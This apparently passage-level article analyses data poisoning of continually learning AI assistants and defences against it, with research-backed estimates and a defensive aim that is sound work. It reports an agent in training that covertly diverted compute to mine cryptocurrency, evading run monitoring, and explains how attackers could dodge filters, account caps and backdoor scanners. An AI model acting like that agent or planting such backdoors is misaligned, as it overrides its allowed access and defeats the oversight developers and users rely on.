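Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals means altering only about 22 examples. Those examples alone would have left no visible backdoor after clean preference training, but they let the attacker succeed with less poison in the preference data. When the developer used a separate reward model instead of DPO, poisoning either stage alone failed, but poisoning both worked on the larger models.

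Poisoned samples added at different times can combine, even when an earlier attack appears to have failed. But the experiment had two or three distinct training stages, whereas an always-learning assistant might repeat the same kind of update hundreds of times. The percentages also refer to datasets of different sizes, so a total of 1.5% does not always mean the same number of samples.

Two further results suggest limits on how much poison can accumulate. Sanderson and colleagues put a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and a poisoned reward model. The clean stage largely suppressed the original backdoor, and the later poison did not revive it, so one clean round might undo much of an attacker's progress. They also simulated two attackers with different triggers. With DPO, each trigger had its own effect, and the one planted later dominated when both appeared. Poison from unconnected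 attackers therefore should not add up to one strong backdoor unless the attackers happen to teach the model the same thing.

### What frequent updates give an attacker

Souly and colleagues point out that defenders have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples first, and the developer can inspect the data and the model afterwards. Frequent updates weaken this advantage because the attacker can respond too. An attacker can see the result four times a year if a company releases a model every three months, but about 1,750 times if it updates the model every five hours. The attacker can try different wordings, keep those that seem to change the model and stop once the backdoor works, which limits the evidence left behind.

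Observing the model might also help the attacker design better poison. Forethought's list of open problems, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, considers an attacker who might use access to a model partway through training to create data that looks innocent but still changes the model. Insiders, who can examine the weights, are a greater worry here than users, who see only answers.

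An attacker who tests the assistant after each update may learn little from the results. When the number of poisoned samples is near the threshold, chance can decide whether a backdoor forms, so several updates might have no visible effect before one has a large effect. Testing can also undermine the attack. If the attacker types the trigger and the assistant answers normally, the developer might train on that conversation, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger. An attacker could avoid this by testing from an account with training switched off, but the trigger might still appear in the developer's logs.

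Updates from user data could also remove the clean final stage of training. Subramani and Arike, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, ask which current safety techniques will work less well as agents keep learning. Safety training is an obvious candidate because it currently comes late in training and can correct some of what came before. If the assistant then learns from its users, the last data to affect its weights may be the attacker's. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that nothing separates the weights responsible for safe behaviour from those that later learning changes. A developer could add clean safety training at the end, but would have to repeat it after every update.

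### Evaluations that expire

Safety tests are useful only if the model people use resembles the one the testers examined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current practice depends on freezing the weights after testing. It imagines a coding assistant that refuses to write malware during testing and then learns from its users for six months. Many of the people who object to its refusals are honest security workers. If the assistant learns from whether users are satisfied, it gradually refuses less, and by the end of the six months the test results no longer describe the model in use. It may also learn more about attack techniques from legitimate discussions.

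In this example, nobody is trying to corrupt the assistant. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues imagine an attacker who sends a series of apparently harmless chemistry questions, each of which slightly weakens the assistant's refusals. They argue that current tests assume a model behaves the same way over time and for every user, and that continual learning breaks both assumptions. Similarly, if developers tuned the monitors that watch a model in use on the released version, those monitors may raise false alarms about things the model has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned at Davos that learning after release could invalidate earlier safety tests.

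Pacchiardi and colleagues consider retesting a model after each update ideal but infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative adds that a system that also learns from its tests may become better at passing them without becoming safer.

How much of this applies depends on the product. The five-hour cycle that Jackson and colleagues describe leaves time for automated tests, so developers can retest a single shared model several times a day. These tests can catch a model that has become worse at coding, but expert testing for dangerous abilities takes much too long to fit into the same cycle.

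Ordinary tests would probably miss a backdoor in a frozen model too, so it matters more that evaluations go out of date for changes anyone could observe, such as weaker refusals. Frozen weights still help against backdoors, because researchers can search the same model for months and their findings apply to everyone who uses it.

### Shared weights and separate weights

When all users share the same weights, a successful attack can reach all of them, but the attacker's data competes with everyone else's. Separate weights limit the damage but remove most of that competition.

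| | One model for everyone | One model per organisation | One model per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could poison it | Any user whose data the developer selects | Members, and outsiders whose text they work with | The user, and outsiders whose text the assistant learns from |
| Whom an attack harms | Potentially everyone | The organisation | That user |
| Inclusion probability | Possibly very low | Probably higher | Perhaps close to 100% |
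| Testing every version | Possible if updates are hours apart | Harder, because there are many versions | Impractical for millions of users |

Suppose a developer trains a separate model for a company with 200 programmers, using every session, and each programmer has 20 sessions a day. A dishonest employee could contribute 250 poisoned sessions in under two weeks. If the model were shared with other customers and each session had a 0.1% chance of being used for training, the same employee would need about 34 years at the same rate. Poisoning the company's model would harm far fewer people than poisoning a shared one, but they would be the employee's colleagues, whose passwords and code might be what the attacker wanted.

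Poisoned samples are most likely to enter the training data of personal models, where they would harm the fewest people. In *Guardian Angels*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2025) proposes an assistant that keeps learning to imitate one person's values and preferences, partly to protect that person against increasingly powerful AI. Strangers could poison it only through emails and other outside text it learned from, not through their own accounts.

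An assistant with a separate model for each user would have to learn quickly from little data, which might make it easier to poison. A developer could speed up learning by training several times on each example or by raising the learning rate, which reduced the number of poisoned samples needed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. An outsider might therefore need fewer samples than the counts from larger training runs suggest, but would have to poison many separate models to reach many victims.

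### The case that continual updating is dangerous

There are good reasons to worry about continual updating. Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models and datasets grow. Transformer argues that bad actors could easily corrupt a model that updated on every piece of feedback. Pacchiardi and colleagues, like the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argue that current safety testing cannot keep up with a system that changes constantly.

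An attacker could keep trying for years with little effort and might need to succeed only once, so the developer would have to keep poison out of every update. Sampling protects the model only while the developer trains on a small part of the data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes immense pressure towards assistants that adapt and stay current. To make an assistant learn faster, a developer would be tempted to use more of each day's conversations, learn more from each one and release the result sooner. These changes would raise the inclusion probability, lower the number of samples needed and leave less time to find the poison. Low inclusion probabilities today would therefore be weak evidence that an assistant designed to learn continually would be safe from poisoning.

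### The case that the practical risk is unproven

Much of the opposing case comes from the researchers who measured the small counts. Souly and colleagues stress that they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack, and Anthropic regards getting poison into the training data as the main difficulty for an attacker. Even the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks continual learning at scale in frontier models is still fairly far off by AI standards.

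The obstacles also multiply. Suppose a useful backdoor needs 1,000 samples, the assistant gives the planted answer in 10% of attempts, the developer selects 0.1% of conversations and its filters remove 90% of the poison that remains. The attacker then needs:

1,000 ÷ (0.1 × 0.001 × 0.1) = 100 million submissions

These numbers are invented, like those that gave 500, and individually they are no more extreme than many of the measured ones. Sending that much traffic would be expensive and hard to hide, and the effect might fade before the attacker had sent it all. On this view, 250 is the number of poisoned samples needed for the easiest step.

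That calculation assumes an attacker who does not adapt. Someone who learned what kinds of conversation the developer preferred could make their own conversations more likely both to be selected and to pass the filters. Frequent updates would make those preferences easier to learn.

The sceptical case is most convincing for a consumer assistant with hundreds of millions of users, if its developer trains on a small, filtered sample every few months. It is much weaker for a model that serves one organisation and learns from nearly everything its members do. An attacker there might not need many more submissions than the experiments used, though it is still unclear whether a user can plant a harmful behaviour at all and how long it would last.

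## Defences when a few hundred samples may be enough

If the number of poisoned samples an attack needs hardly grows with the amount of clean data, a developer cannot rely on honest users' data to prevent the attack. A defence then has to cope with a few hundred poisoned samples among millions. Many standard measures do this poorly, because removing most of the poisoned samples can still leave enough for the attack to succeed. The most effective measures either cap how much any one person can contribute or limit what a compromised model can do.

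### Filtering and near-duplicates

A filter's recall is the fraction of poisoned items it catches. If an attacker submits *m* poisoned items and needs *n* of them in the training data, the filter stops the attack only if its recall exceeds 1 − *n*/*m*. The attacker can raise that threshold by submitting more poisoned items.

| Poisoned items submitted | Recall required if 250 are enough | Recall required if the attack needs 1,000 |
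|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 75% | More than 0% |
| 10,000 | More than 97.5% | More than 90% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.75% | More than 99% |

These figures assume that everything the filter misses goes into training. If the developer trains on only a sample of it, the attacker needs more submissions. In both cases, a filter that catches 90% of poisoned samples multiplies the number of submissions needed by ten, and one that catches 99% multiplies it by a hundred.

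Harmful behaviours may need more than a few hundred poisoned examples. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents of 4 and 9 billion parameters on about 2,400 clean examples of finished tasks, plus poisoned examples in which the agent ran an attacker's command. With up to about 240 poisoned examples, the one backdoor they tested at that level never worked on unfamiliar code repositories, although it sometimes worked on tasks like those in training. With about 600, average success rates on unfamiliar repositories ranged from 33% to 63% across three planted behaviours, and with about 1,200 they ranged from 84% to 95%. The amount of clean data stayed the same, so the experiment cannot show whether success depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data.

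High recall usually comes with false alarms. Suppose a filter catches 80% of 1,000 poisoned conversations and wrongly flags 1% of a million clean ones. It flags 800 poisoned conversations and 10,000 clean ones, so about 7% of what it flags is poisoned. Having people read all the flagged conversations would be expensive, but a developer can discard them and lose 1% of the clean data. That loss may matter more than its size suggests, because the wrongly flagged conversations probably include unusual ones, such as those in rare languages or about specialised work, where the model has most to learn.

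A filter's recall is also limited by the kind of poisoned sample it faces. Filtering works against samples with wrong labels but not against correctly labelled ones, which differ little from clean data, according to *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) defines correctly labelled poisoned samples as those whose labels a human checker would accept. Wan and colleagues showed that such samples can plant a backdoor, though less efficiently than wrongly labelled ones.

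Upvotes on insecure code resemble wrong labels, and a developer could catch some of them by running a security scanner on every upvoted program. It is much harder to tell whether an upvote on a confident product recommendation is wrong.

Removing near-duplicates takes little compute and doesn't require guessing what the attacker wants. But the attacker can vary the wording to avoid it, and this may even strengthen the attack, since Wan and colleagues' broadest attack worked much better when they spread the poisoned samples over more kinds of task.

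The attacker cannot vary the trigger freely, so a developer could look for phrases that are rare in general but appear in a few hundred conversations from a small group of accounts. New product names and error messages would produce the same pattern, so a match would be grounds for suspicion but not proof of an attack. This search would also miss triggers made of ordinary words and triggers that depend on a situation, such as the date.

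### Limits on each account

A developer can cap each account's contributions without being able to recognise poisoned samples. If each account can supply at most *L* training items, an attacker who needs 250 poisoned items must control at least 250/*L* accounts, which is 50 accounts with a cap of five and 250 with a cap of one.

The period the cap covers matters a great deal for an always-learning assistant. If the cap is one item per account per update and the model updates every five hours, a single account could contribute 250 items in 52 days. Clean training in between might erase some of their effect, but a cap over several months or over the life of the account would be safer.

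An attacker can get around per-account limits by opening multiple accounts. Requiring a payment or a verified phone number makes each account more expensive, but 50 accounts at $20 each would still cost only $1,000. The developer can also look for accounts that share payment details, network addresses or habits.

Caps on each person's sessions are hardest to use where data is scarce. If a model serves one company's 200 programmers, and each has 20 sessions a working day, they produce roughly 84,000 sessions a month. With a cap of ten sessions per person per month, a dishonest employee would need 25 months to supply 250 poisoned sessions, but the developer would have only 2,000 sessions a month to train on.

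A developer could put all of an account's samples into the same batch. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoning was less efficient when poisoned samples were packed into the same batches, so this would weaken an attack from a single busy account without discarding its data. The defence is inferred from an attack experiment and has not been tested. It would not help against an attack spread across many accounts.

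### Voting among models trained on separate data

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee, and in a few the guarantee is a number of poisoned samples. That is the right unit if the count is what matters. Levine and Feizi (2020) proposed one in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, which works as follows:

1. A fixed rule, which looks only at the sample itself, assigns each training sample to one of *k* groups.
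2. The developer trains *k* separate models, one on each group.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Adding a poisoned sample changes only one group, so it can change only one model's vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has *a* votes and the runner-up has *b*, overturning the result takes at least (*a* − *b*)/2 poisoned samples, regardless of the size of the dataset. With 1,000 models and a vote of 700 to 200, an attacker needs 250 samples even to force a tie.

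To withstand 250 poisoned samples with this method, a developer must train at least 501 models, even if they all agree, each on only about 0.2% of the data. Levine and Feizi tested the method on image classifiers. On a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, they could guarantee at least half of the test results against more than 500 inserted images. On small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, which are harder to classify, they could guarantee the same share against nine.

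The method suits assistants poorly because 501 models writing a paragraph will hardly ever write the same one, and the developer would have to run all of them for every answer. It is more plausible for the reward model in preference training, which only has to choose between two answers. A developer could divide the ratings into groups by account instead of by sample, train a small reward model on each group and take a majority vote. One account could then change only one vote, however many ratings it submitted. The guarantee would cover the choice between two answers, but not the behaviour of an assistant trained on thousands of such choices.

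### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a method for keeping a trained model from revealing any one person's data by limiting how much that data can affect the model. This also limits poisoning. In the user-level version, the developer calculates a weight update from each user's data, scales down any update larger than a fixed size, and adds random noise to the sum of the updates.

The guarantee compares training with and without one user's data. For any possible outcome, such as "the model has a backdoor":

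P(outcome with the user) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(outcome without the user) + *δ*

A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection, and *δ* is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose *ε* is 1, we ignore *δ*, and a particular backdoor has a one-in-a-million chance of forming without an attacker. One malicious user can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million, whatever they submit.

For a group of *m* colluding users, however, the factor becomes *e*^(*mε*). Ten users could raise the chance to as much as 2.2%, and with 14 the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer rules anything out. With an *ε* of 0.1, it would take 139 users to reach that point, but training would require much more noise. Even when the limit exceeds 100%, the attack may still fail because the scaling and noise continue to weaken each contribution, but the developer has no proof that it will.

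Repeated updates also weaken the guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the *ε* values add up, so a user who contributes to 100 updates at 0.1 each has a total of 10. The developer would again have to cap how many updates each account can influence.

In 2024 Charles, Ganesh and colleagues applied user-level privacy to fine-tuning language models with hundreds of millions of parameters. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with differential privacy, at an *ε* of up to 2. But it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, not users, so for the one-in-a-million backdoor the limit becomes useless at seven poisoned sequences. Google said VaultGemma performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier, and a company competing on quality would be reluctant to accept such a loss. The models in both projects are also much smaller than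 leading assistants.

### Scanning the finished model

Defenders have the advantage of being able to inspect the model after the attacker has acted. This helps most when the developer keeps the training data, because the developer can then trace a suspicious phrase found in the model to the samples and accounts it came from.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to find such phrases without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on three signs of a backdoor:

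- When the trigger appears, the model concentrates on it almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
- Backdoored models tend to have memorised their poisoned samples. Given only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat, they often reproduce fragments of those samples, including the trigger.
- Parts of a trigger, or damaged versions of it, often work too, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

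The scanner collects memorised text from the model, picks out recurring fragments, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't need to retrain the model, only run it. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported that it was effective, with few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so developers can use it but ordinary customers usually can't.

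The scanner suits backdoors that always produce the same response, and has more difficulty with open-ended behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that it rebuilt a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. The scanner might also miss triggers that depend on context, or backdoors that an attacker has trained not to respond to inexact versions of the trigger.

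The scanner may work less well on a backdoor planted by a few hundred user conversations, because fewer samples may leave less memorised text to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning (2026)* tested a related weakness on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in a fictional series. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one related to the subject, and that one would not have triggered the backdoor. Clean training could remove another clue, because it made Souly and colleagues' backdoor less likely to respond to anything other than its exact trigger.

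A model with one known trigger may contain others. Sivapiromrat and colleagues planted three backdoors in the same model, using 150 poisoned examples for each. Each backdoor worked about as well as it did alone, with differences of less than two percentage points. When the triggers were similar, fragments of them worked more often. The first word of one trigger succeeded 43% of the time in a model with only that trigger and 71% of the time in a model with several similar ones. A scanner might therefore find similar triggers more easily.

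Researchers can also try to detect when a backdoor activates, rather than search for the phrase that activates it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites simple classifiers that detected imminent misbehaviour almost perfectly from the internal activity of test models built to have backdoors. It cautions that an attacker who knew of the detector might train the model to evade it, and that the result might not hold for other models.

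In November 2026 Microsoft publicised a different kind of check, which compares a model with its base version. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, with no training, was enough to make an agent run an attacker's command. AI agents could spot the edits, as Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) also reports. Reliable detection required the original weights, so Microsoft recommends making the comparison for each new version of a model before release and after every update.

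That is good practice against someone who tampers with stored weights, but it probably does little against poisoned conversations. Tampering stands out because it changes a few groups of weights by a large amount, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights slightly. A backdoor learned from user data would come from ordinary fine-tuning. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, adds that no scan can prove a model safe.

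### Watching what the model does

If a backdoor is already active during training, the developer can look for it in transcripts of the model's attempts. Lai and colleagues planted a behaviour that spread during clean reinforcement learning, and they tried two general-purpose tools on such transcripts.

Llama Guard 3, a standard safety classifier, flagged 13 of 409 responses from the Claude Haiku 4.5 run as unsafe, but none of the 13 involved the attacker's server. The classifier is meant to detect toxic or harmful content, and sending a question to an outside address looks like normal tool use. The researchers then had Claude Haiku audit a sample, refining its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts and was right about one, a precision of 4.5%.

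Lai and colleagues think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would probably have caught the behaviour, but they leave open whether a purpose-built detector would work. Comparing every outside address the model contacted with a list of permitted ones would require no judgement about harm.

A real case supports this simpler approach. According to Lai and colleagues, an agent that Alibaba was training opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had planted the behaviour. Monitoring of the training run missed it, but the cloud provider's firewall flagged it.

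Lai and colleagues advise testing the model both before and after reinforcement learning, because that stage can strengthen a planted behaviour. For an assistant that keeps learning, this means testing after every update.

### Repair

A developer who knows what a backdoor does can train against it, as Souly and colleagues did with their German backdoor. Repairing a model is much harder when the developer doesn't know what is wrong with it.

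Further training on clean data is an unreliable defence. Sivapiromrat and colleagues cite one study in which it partly restored poisoned models and another in which it failed. Syros and colleagues gave their poisoned agents a short period of clean reinforcement learning, and the backdoors barely changed (from 94.8% to 96.2% in the smaller model and from 84.1% to 83.8% in the larger). This training was part of the attack, meant to restore the coding ability that the poisoned examples had damaged. It lasted at most 22 updates, so it does not show what months of learning from users would do.

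More targeted repairs exist for small models. Sivapiromrat and colleagues compared the weights of clean and poisoned models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, then reset and retrained only the parts that differed most, mainly in the early layers. They report that this removed the triggered behaviour while changing few weights. The developer of an always-learning assistant would normally have an earlier version to compare with, but could not be sure it was clean.

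Removing the parts of a model that recognise a trigger may not disable a backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria studied harmless backdoors that made models with 1 and 8 billion parameters switch language. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so their method could help repair a backdoor that a developer had already found.

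### Staged release and rollback

Returning to an earlier version of the model is the surest repair because it does not depend on understanding the backdoor, but choosing the version is difficult. A developer who updates a model every five hours and finds a backdoor after 60 days will have released 288 versions in that time. The first poisoned samples may have arrived well before the backdoor was strong enough to notice, so the last version that passes a test for the behaviour might still have some of the poison's effect in its weights.

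After restoring old weights, the developer has to remove the poisoned samples and train again on the rest to recover what the model had learned since. That requires the data itself and a record of which data went into each update, but privacy rules can limit how long the developer keeps the data. A developer who deletes conversations after 30 days could restore weights from 60 days ago but could not repeat the first 30 days of training that followed.

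Staged release means giving an update to a small group of users before everyone else. It is a sensible protection against changes that people notice, like the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update, but the first group is unlikely to type a secret trigger. Staged release may still slow an attacker down. If only 1% of users receive a new version in its first week, an attacker with one account will usually have to wait to learn whether the latest poisoned samples worked.

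Standard tests at each stage will not reveal a good backdoor. After the attack and the clean training, the smaller of Syros and colleagues' agents scored 35.6% on one set of coding tasks, compared with 31.0% for the original model. Another of their backdoors worked only when the software running the agent offered a particular tool, and its success rate under a different program was zero. Developers should therefore test each version with the software and tools that customers will use.

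### Limiting the damage

Limits on a model's actions work equally well whether it was trained on ten poisoned samples or ten thousand. They matter most for agents, because a backdoored agent can act on a user's computer. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, which recommends checking where a model came from, screening its behaviour, running it in an isolated environment and giving it access only to the tools it needs.

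According to Pogorelec, Microsoft's guidance on edited neurons also recommends limiting outgoing network traffic and requiring human approval for consequential actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. Blocking traffic to unknown servers prevents an agent from sending passwords to them, no matter how many poisoned conversations trained it to try.

These restrictions make agents less convenient, since people use them partly to avoid approving every command. They also don't prevent harm caused by the answer itself. A poisoned assistant can stay within its permissions and still suggest insecure code that the user accepts.

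### What fits between frequent updates

A company that releases a model every few months has time to run nearly all of these checks, but one that updates its model every few hours has time for only some of them.

| Measure | Within a five-hour cycle? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and near-duplicate removal | Yes | Some useful data |
| Account caps | Yes | Data from the heaviest users |
| Permitted network addresses | Yes | Tasks that need other sites |
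| Automated tests in the customer's setup | Yes, if short | Computing time on every update |
| Trigger scanning | Perhaps, for one shared model | Computing time, and review of the candidates |
| User-level differential privacy | Yes, but the guarantee weakens with each update | Quality |
| Voting among hundreds of models | Unlikely | Training and running every model |
| Expert testing, or a staged release lasting days | No | A delay of days or weeks |

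The slow checks can cover a fast-moving model if the developer runs them on a saved version, say once a week. A backdoor could then be in use for a week, plus the length of the check, before anyone found it. To reduce this exposure, the developer could let frequent updates affect only low-risk features and hold back any version that can run commands until the slow checks are finished.

Developers could also hold new conversations for a month before training on them, which would give them time to find and ban malicious accounts. This delay would suit periodic retraining on stored chats, but not Cursor's method, which needs reactions to the current model. For products like that, account caps and limits on what the agent can do are the easiest protections to keep, because they work without anyone identifying the poisoned data before the next update.
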